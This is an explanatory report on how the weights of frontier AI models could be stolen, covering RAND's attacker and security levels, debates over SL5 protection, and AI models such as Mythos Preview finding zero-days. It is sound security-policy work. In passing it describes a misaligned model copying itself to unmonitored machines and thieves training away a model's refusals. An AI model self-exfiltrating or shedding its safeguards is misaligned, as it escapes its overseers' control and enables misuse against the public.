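# How the Weights of Frontier AI Models Could Be Stolen

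## What model weights are and what stealing them involves

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training starts with weights that are close to random and adjusts them slightly, over and over, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts well. All of the trained model's abilities depend on its weights, which are stored in files, so anyone who copies those files has the core of the model.

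A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their frontier models without releasing the weights. A customer sends a question over the internet, and the company's servers run the model (a step called inference) and send back an answer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, is the main public reference on how weights could be stolen. Security reviewers and journalists now use its scales of attackers and defences, which this section sets out.

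### Why the weights and not the code

Training a frontier model takes computing power, data, and many engineering techniques, and the weights are what that investment produces. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures date from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so the $78 million that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

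A thief with the weights needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which includes how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because many engineers must know it and it is small enough for one of them to memorize and take out. A thief might also infer it from the layout of the weight files.

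Stolen weights can be used immediately, but someone who steals the source code for training a model still needs the chips, data and engineers to run it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast between weights and know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A rival that stole this method before it was published would not have gained a model, but it could have improved every model it trained afterward. They therefore think some know-how is worth more than any single set of weights.

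The owner also cannot revoke stolen weights the way it would change a stolen password, because it has no way to alter or delete a copy on someone else's machine. If the thief publishes the weights, guarding the original copy no longer achieves anything.

### How large they are and where the copies sit

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (individual learned numbers) multiplied by the storage each one takes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. At two bytes, a common format, it takes up two terabytes, and at half a byte it takes up about 500 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. The one-terabyte version needs at least 13 accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models) to load if each has 80 gigabytes of memory. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models already reached terabytes and would keep growing. It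 considered this an advantage for defenders, because a terabyte is harder to move unnoticed than a page of code.

The weights rarely exist in only one place. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection. During training, the weights are spread over many accelerators, and developers save copies along the way in case something fails. In the research environment, staff experiment on the trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples). Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, often before anyone outside has seen it. Public deployment through an API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model, puts the weights on servers that must answer requests from the internet at all hours. In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model itself, so a copy sits in a building that the developer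 may not control.

Almost nobody in these five environments needs to be able to read the whole file. A customer needs answers, and a researcher usually needs to run an experiment and see the result. RAND bases much of its advice on this fact. It recommends keeping few copies and letting people work with them only through software that offers no way to copy the weights out.

### Theft as a chain

Stealing weights takes several steps, and a technique that achieves one of them may be useless for the next. In outline:

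1. The attacker gets in. This could mean exploiting a software flaw, using an employee's login, tampering with a product the company buys, or walking through a door. An insider, a person with legitimate access who steals or helps a thief, starts with this step already behind them.
2. The attacker reaches the weights. Most computers at an AI company hold no weights, so a foothold on a random laptop is worth little until it leads to the servers that do.
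3. The attacker reads them unencrypted. Encrypted files are noise without the key. Conventional accelerators can only compute on decrypted weights, however, so the readable numbers have to exist somewhere while the model runs.
4. The attacker takes them out, over a network or on a physical device. Security specialists call this exfiltration, and it is where the terabytes get in the way.
5. The attacker runs them, which requires the architecture and enough accelerators.

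Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about real operations, which typically combine several techniques from different categories, in sequence or in parallel. A defender could stop a theft at any of the five steps in the chain, but attackers can reach each step by many routes, and closing one leaves the others open. Nevo and colleagues warn that in most cases weakness to a single route can compromise an organisation's security. They recommend several layers of protection because they assume some will fail.

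### What a thief gains

Some of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model's weights. Filters check questions and answers, staff close abusers' accounts, and as a last resort the developer can shut the service down. None of these controls applies to a stolen copy. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy will also refuse them at first, but the thief can train it further until it stops.

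Even if a developer could make a model always do what the people in charge of it want, the developer would still need to keep the weights safe. After a theft, different people would be in charge of the copy, and its reliable obedience would make it more useful to them.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty blog post, Banerjee argues that selling access to a stolen model would probably be unprofitable, because a thief without the developer's chips and economies of scale could not match its prices. Misuse is a stronger motive. A buyer or a government could remove the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief might also sell the weights to another state. Banerjee guesses at prices above $100 million but doubts that figure, because a freely downloadable model only a few months behind the frontier would make the stolen one worth much less.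 Such a model would also weaken the motive for misuse. RAND likewise lists the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere among the factors to consider when deciding how heavily to protect a model.

The motive Banerjee takes most seriously is speeding up AI research with a stolen, unreleased model. If such a model made research five times faster (his hypothetical figure), a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much. Copies used only inside the company are therefore among the most attractive targets. He also considers activists who would publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model that copies itself to machines where nobody is watching it. He thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because doing so would seriously harm their diplomatic relations and the developer could prove ownership, for example by having trained the model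 to react to a secret phrase.

It is less clear how much a thief could learn from the weights about how the developer made the model. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture and little else, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can also expose some of the innovations behind them. In either case, a thief would need more than the stolen weights to build the next model.

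### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

An amateur and an intelligence agency might both want to steal a model's weights, but defences that stop the amateur will not stop the agency. Nevo and colleagues therefore sort attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each level includes the abilities of all the levels below it.

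| Level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
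| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have the reverse |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
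| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and ransomware gangs. They have little in common, but RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budgets also understate the resources states bring to an operation, because an agency that has already developed a way into a widely used browser can use it again on the next target for very little.

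The matching scale for defenders runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs (OC1), SL2 most opportunistic professionals (OC2), SL3 crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), and SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4). An SL5 system is defined more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. A stronger claim would be hard to support because the attackers' methods are secret. RAND reprinted both scales unchanged in its 2026 report.

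News reports now use these security levels, which come from a think-tank paper. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Israeli news site ynet, relaying the report in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), said the assessments placed both companies at level 3 or slightly below. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. If the rating is right, the companies can keep out most criminals but cannot count on keeping out a capable government.

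### How RAND scored the routes

Nevo and colleagues list 38 routes by which an attacker might advance towards the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing logins
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing it
- attacks specific to AI systems
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- supply chains
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees

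The researchers listed a route if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public.

Each route has five scores, one for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These percentages are for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, not a frontier developer. Where a route consists of beating a particular defence, the scorers assumed that the company has that defence. An operation counts as a success if the technique brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

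The chance of a complete theft can be far lower than RAND's scores suggest. If an operation needs four steps and each works 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten attempts at 20% each, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. At 5% each, it is still 40%. Both per-attempt chances fall within RAND's lowest score, so a developer that many groups want to rob should not read a 1 as "impossible". Real attempts are not fully independent, because a company that catches the first intruder may close the gap before the second arrives, and a flaw that lets in one group may let in all of them.

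RAND also used the scores to assign defensive measures to security levels. It generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the route the measure defends against. A route that scores 1 for crime syndicates therefore adds nothing by itself to the requirements for SL3, even if their true chance of success is close to 20%. In the table of scores, nine of the 38 routes score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher only for states. RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, which is a reason for caution about these figures.

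The scores are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security officials, senior staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats, then showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. The published number is a rounded "center of mass" of their opinions and was not calculated by a formula, although the researchers discarded claims that known cases contradicted. It is also unclear whose chances the number describes. A note to the table refers to an arbitrary attacker from the level, while the accompanying explanation refers to the attacker best suited to the route. These could be very different people for OC3, which includes both insiders and outside gangs.

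The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3, but they disagreed widely about OC4 and OC5, and about routes outside everyday computer security, such as physical intrusion and compromised suppliers. Most of them agreed that nobody knew what the scores should be for routes specific to AI. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers who matter most to a frontier developer. RAND gives several reasons to suspect that the scores for these attackers are too low, mainly that the public record contains only the operations that somebody discovered and disclosed.

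The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked seven routes, including all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly. The 2026 report scored routes to know-how rather than weights, so it does not update the older table.

### Known cases

In 2024, RAND counted one certain leak of the weights of a model that was then among the best in the world, and a second leak that was debatable. It cited press reports about LLaMA, a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither leak could be undone. However, these cases are poor evidence on whether an outsider could break into the servers of a company that guards its weights closely.

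No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026, and ynet still describes such a theft as something that might happen. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies have publicly accused China-based companies of distillation, which means training one's own model on another model's answers and does not require the other model's weights.

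The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that model weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. According to RAND, most sustained intrusions by well-resourced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

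## Four views on whether weights can be kept from a determined thief

The experts RAND (2024) consulted disagreed widely about what it would take to stop the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed far less about criminals, as they did in their scores for the routes.

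Most developers want security to match the risk that each model poses. A group of engineers and policy researchers thinks developers could protect weights even from a state's top-priority operation if they start work years ahead. Sceptics expect such an operation to succeed whatever the developer does. A fourth view is that weights are the wrong thing to guard first. Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

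### Matching security to the risk

The developers' case begins with the drawbacks of strict security. Google DeepMind (2024) warned when it introduced its first safety framework that stronger security measures "may also slow down the rate of innovation" and make AI capabilities less widely available. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it therefore set security in tiers and kept the strictest for the models that pose the greatest risk. In the current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), proportionality is still central to deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient.

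Some experts interviewed by RAND insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. At a company where hundreds of researchers experiment on the newest model, the cut would change how everyone works. RAND thinks tightly restricted software interfaces could ease the conflict, but the experts disagreed most about the benefits of the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. In a separate study of the government's role, RAND researchers also warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation.

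Developers also argue that established security methods can do much to protect weights. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational practices draws heavily on ordinary cybersecurity, including using several layers of defence, giving each person only the access they need, and requiring two or more administrators to approve any critical operation. In June 2026 the Forum's director told a US House subcommittee that frontier AI does not need new security practices just because it is new, although he expects established ones to need adapting (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). RAND's advice partly supports this view. It generally recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before paying for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply.

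Competition gives developers another reason to limit what they promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to install protections while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy did commit the company to pausing if its safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic now promises "moonshot" research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to have such security by a given date.

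*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, proposes a more specific way to match security to risk, which it calls differential security. Companies would, by default, apply a stricter standard to the models they use internally that pose more risk than their leading public model. The rest of the company could work much as before.

The weak point is that the developer decides what is proportionate. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft or sabotage could cause, and that it falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit spreads across society. Even a developer that weighed its own costs and losses honestly would therefore invest too little in security.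 Nevo's example was Google DeepMind, which at the time planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The company has since added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Proportionate security also depends on seeing a dangerous capability early enough to prepare for it. Meserole's finding that progress has stayed close to its trend is encouraging. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a demanding software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%. But that forecast covered one year, and a secure building or a new chip takes longer than that to produce.

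### Starting years ahead

The SL5 Task Force exists because of those lead times. It is a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner have led it since its founding in March 2025. It began with about 40 people, and a year later its technical side alone had 100, including engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data centre operators. In its draft standard, the Task Force thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among other contributors, but cautions that being listed does not imply endorsement.

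The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to move now. The first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), therefore concentrates on what takes longest: constructing facilities, procuring hardware and building up an organisation's capabilities, including staff vetting. Chip security features, for example, take years to develop, and a customer can influence a chip's design only while the manufacturer is still working on it, so a developer that waited for an emergency would find no suitable chips to buy.

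The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make severe isolation easier to accept. The network they describe has no outside connections and is for training and internal use. It is much less clear whether a company could protect a model to this level and still let the public use it. RAND wrote in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need more research and development, and Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, listed whether inference could continue at SL5 at all as an open problem.

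RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" because several of the necessary products did not exist. But it had deliberately left out any measure that required novel research or might prove infeasible, which suggests that the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and money. The Task Force is slightly less confident because it also wants to protect models from sabotage through poisoned data, which it concedes may need research breakthroughs.

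Time is the larger difficulty. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology writes that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has been automated. The draft standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, the first year the Task Force hopes to have the SL5 option ready. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, and thought the whole effort was "probably about three years late". The press has since reported ratings of level 3 or slightly below for OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggest little movement, though neither set of figures comes from a published audit.

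Thiergart still thinks the goal is achievable, and says that even an attempt that fell short would at least make attacks far more expensive. She does not expect any design to contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely. In a profile for the Foresight Institute, she says one purpose of the work is to gain time to find technical ways of making such systems safe.

Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, wants the US government to take charge. His proposed sprint would last two to three years, with the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinating the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. It has five parts:

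- Software: government specialists would refine techniques for auditing the code that AI companies depend on and share them with the companies, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and prove mathematically that it behaves as intended.
- Hardware: agencies would release anti-tampering technology that they have so far kept to themselves, map the supply chain from factory to data centre, and perhaps stockpile critical components as the country stockpiles oil.
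- Personnel: new screening might need exemptions from employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.
- Facilities: small pilot sites would come first, able to run models but not to train them from scratch. They could double as emergency shelters for a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training.
- Operations: the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception, and companies would have to fix whatever they found.

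Full-scale secure data centres would follow the pilots and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants the protections to be available in case they are needed. He argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI down, because nobody has to use them until the need is clear. This only partly answers the developers' complaint about lost productivity, since a company would still lose productivity once it switched the protections on.

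People who think SL5 is achievable disagree about how much of it companies could manage alone. *AI Security Priorities* holds that only the government has the necessary powers, such as counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators. Thiergart also wants government help but doubts that the government's usual methods would suit the industry. She argues that security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not US citizens, strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much, and few researchers would move to a desert to work beside the machines. The draft standard leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. At a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, made time for both SL5 and a less ambitious goal, scheduling Thiergart's talk on SL5 directly before a RAND presentation on a standard for SL3.

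### Expecting a state to succeed

Sceptics can point to RAND's own examples of organisations that took security seriously and still suffered severe breaches, which include US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. RAND did not name the experts who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, or detail their arguments. A fuller version of the sceptical case appears in the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

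Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had written there that a developer whose AI made research ten times faster would want "fully state proof" security, by which he meant SL5. A commenter called jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that no such thing exists. Greenblatt withdrew the word "fully" and explained that he meant an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. He was not claiming the complete security that jbash had said was impossible.

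They also had different attackers in mind. jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important aims, on a level with its own survival. Greenblatt meant one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks that year, which is close to RAND's OC5. After Greenblatt explained this, jbash accepted that it was a lesser threat but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" against it for two years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about definitions, but they still disagreed about the odds, and neither offered a calculation.

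RAND's definition of SL5 differs from both, since it sets no period and no percentage beyond "most" OC5 operations. Greenblatt's version is more demanding but still leaves considerable risk. If the danger is the same every year, an 80 to 90% chance of keeping the weights for two years means a 5 to 11% chance of theft each year. Over six years, the chance of keeping them falls to 51 to 73%. If three developers each met the standard and each faced such an effort for two years, the chance that none of them lost its weights would also be 51 to 73%, assuming the attempts are independent. Two years may be enough for a model whose value lies in being ahead of its rivals. It is less reassuring for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, because the model would still have that ability after a better one came out.

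jbash's other argument is about people rather than technology. He thinks the isolation and supply-chain rules in RAND's plan are needed, and that no company will accept them. In his experience, clients who heard what real assurance would take refused it, then installed something much weaker and treated it as equivalent. He suspected that this had already begun in RAND's list, which calls for a "completely isolated network" and then for strict limits on its external connections. The Task Force's draft keeps the requirement for isolation, but a draft is no test of his prediction. The test will come when a company has to give up its connections.

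If adequate security would effectively shut a developer down, a developer that adopts it will lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't. jbash would therefore put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft, although he did not say how. He doubted that developers would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail. RAND also considers planning for the aftermath important, but left it out of its report.

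### Guarding something else first

Even if a developer could secure its weights perfectly, a rival might still catch up by learning its methods, training a model to imitate its model's answers, or downloading an open model that is a few months behind. Each of these arguments has prominent backers, though none of them recommends leaving weights unguarded. Together, the arguments suggest that additional money might do more good if spent on something other than protecting weights.

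The argument from methods is the most developed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can isolate weights in one file, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. RAND notes that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose methods were three years out of date would need more than twenty times as much computing power for the same result. Thiergart agrees that such secrets, sometimes only a couple of lines of code, are much harder to protect than weights. A defence that relies on the large size of the weight files does not protect these secrets.

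A rival can imitate a model without breaking in. Meserole told Congress that industrial-scale distillation transfers a model's capabilities to a rival without the safeguards, and that efforts to secure US critical infrastructure will fail unless someone tackles distillation at the same time. According to the guess quoted earlier, a stolen model would lose much of its price if a free one trailed it by only a few months. Guarding the model would also lose much of its value in that case. Google DeepMind similarly says of its safeguards in general that some have far less value to society if other developers of equally capable models do not adopt them.

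Thiergart's reply does not depend on the United States being ahead. She argues that if China had caught up, each side would have a stronger motive to sabotage the other's models, especially once AI was doing most of the research and a delay of weeks might be impossible to make up. Many of the defences that keep a thief from copying weights also keep a saboteur from altering them. Unreleased models are another problem for the view she is answering, because outsiders cannot imitate answers they never see.

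### Where the views part

None of these people has published predictions for each route. The predictions in the table follow from their general positions. The sections below cover the questions in the same order as the table.

| Question | Match security to the risk | Start years ahead | Expect a state to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers close off software flaws and stolen logins in time? | Yes, against criminals, with standard controls | Yes, if very little software runs near the weights | No, because states will hold flaws that nobody else knows of |
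| Can they trust suppliers and their code? | Enough, after reviewing the important ones | Yes, if they choose and inspect suppliers early | No, and they will refuse the rules that might help |
| Can they trust people with access? | Mostly, with monitoring and joint approval | Yes, with much deeper vetting, perhaps by government | No, because a state needs only one recruit |
| Can they hide weights from the servers that use them? | Not essential yet for most models | Yes, with chips designed for it | No, because a file in use is exposed somewhere |
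| Can they protect machines from people nearby? | Yes, against ordinary intruders | Yes, in purpose-built facilities | Not for years against a state |
| Can they stop terabytes at the exit? | Often, by watching for unusual transfers | Yes, with physical limits on the connection | Only until the limits get in the way of work |
| Does copying through the public interface make theft unnecessary? | Partly, so controls should match the model's risk | Not for models that stay internal | Not for a state that wants the model itself |

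People who would protect something other than the weights first have less at stake in most of these questions. They expect closing the routes to the weights to delay a capable rival by months, and they expect the important losses to come through employees who know the methods and through the public interface. They predict that the answer to the last question will be yes, at least for any model that a developer sells to the public.

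## Can software flaws and stolen logins be closed off in time?

An outsider who breaks into an AI company usually lands on a machine that holds no weights. To reach one that does, the intruder can exploit flaws in the company's software, log in as somebody with permission, or do both. The company can fix the flaws and strengthen the logins, but it has to do so before an intruder uses them. This became harder in 2026 because AI models now find software flaws quickly and cheaply.

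### From a first foothold to the weights

The flaws most useful to a thief let an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. RAND sorts flaws by how close they are to being fixed. Some have a patch that the victim has not installed. For others, the vendor has received a report but has not completed a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet mitigated, so the victim has nothing to install. After finding a flaw, the attacker still has to write an exploit, a program that reliably turns the flaw into access.

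Instead of exploiting a software flaw, an intruder can use a stolen login. The intruder may trick an employee into typing a password into a fake page, guess a weak password, or find a working one in a file that somebody published by accident. Programs have logins too. A program often identifies itself to another program with a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and anyone who copies the token can pose as that program. A stolen login is hard to spot because the company's systems treat the thief as the real user.

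To get further, the intruder looks for a token stored on the first machine, an account with more rights than its owner needs, or a second flaw that turns an ordinary user into an administrator. This is called privilege escalation. For example, an intruder might take over a test server through a flaw and find a token there for the system that installs software across the company, and that system might be able to reach the servers that run the model. None of these three weaknesses exposes the weights by itself, and a different team may be responsible for each.

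### One zero-day or a stock of them

RAND scored individual zero-days separately from "direct access to zero-days at scale". An attacker with a single zero-day loses it once the vendor learns of the flaw and fixes it. An agency with a standing stock, covering many common products, can switch to another. The 2024 scores for both, and for the two main steps that involve logins, were:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
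|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For weaker attackers, people are an easier target than software. RAND estimated that an amateur would have a 40–60% chance of getting closer to the weights by tricking someone, compared with at most 20% by using a zero-day. The amateur would then have a 20–40% chance of widening that access, so both steps together would succeed 8–24% of the time if they were independent. A crime syndicate would have a better than 80% chance at each step, or at least 64% for both under the same assumption. These estimates assume basic defences, so a frontier developer should do better.

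Of these four routes, zero-days at scale had the widest gap between criminals and states, and it was one of the two routes on which RAND's experts differed most. A standing stock of zero-days matters so much because it raises the chance that at least one still works. Suppose a company and its suppliers find and fix 90% of the flaws in the software an intruder must get through. An attacker who holds one zero-day in that software, picked at random, has a 10% chance that it still works, while an attacker who holds 20 has an 88% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9²⁰). A careful agency would also keep the flaws that others are least likely to find, which would improve its odds further.

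### What AI models now find

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their tests of it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

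Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Its largest improvement over Claude Opus 4.6 was in writing exploits. Given flaws already found in Firefox, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. In another test, the researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

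The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and uncovered several flaws, one of them 16 years old. Neither old flaw would have helped a thief much. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not enter it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. More worryingly, the model wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, a related operating system, that gave someone with no login complete control of a server.

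Attackers also need less skill than they used to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it to work overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

Published patches give attackers another opening, because comparing the old code with the new reveals what was wrong. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had written exploits for 18 of 21 flaws that Microsoft had already disclosed. The first took 31 minutes, and each cost less than $2,000. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21, so a company that used those ratings to decide which patches could wait would have delayed fixing some flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit.

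Other developers' models have similar abilities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites tests by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' hacking skills, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over an entire simulated corporate network, which the institute estimated would take human experts several working days. The institute's tests cover the whole path from foothold to control, so they are relevant to RAND's scores for widening access as well as to zero-days.

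The 2024 scores for weaker attackers now look too low if those attackers can use such a model without restrictions. An exploit for under $2,000 is beyond RAND's amateur, who has $1,000, but a lone professional with $10,000 could afford five. The crime syndicate's $1 million would pay for 50 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one. Its score of 2 for zero-days at scale is especially doubtful, because a syndicate could now build up a stock without hiring the researchers that an agency employs. States already scored at or near the top of the scale.

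### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Finding a flaw is now much faster than getting rid of it. One example is PHP2Shell, the name security researchers gave to two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, either flaw let someone with no login run code on a server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

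PHP's maintainers had known about one of the two flaws since an outside audit in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Every fix they considered risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws after AI-assisted reviews. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

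The fix took another ten weeks. The maintainers gave it in advance to the largest web hosts and software distributors, who agreed to keep it secret until everyone could update together. Two days before the release, rumours began to spread on social media. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. On the morning of the release, October 21, a distributor called Chainguard shipped the fix early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it.

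At least one attacker did not need the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

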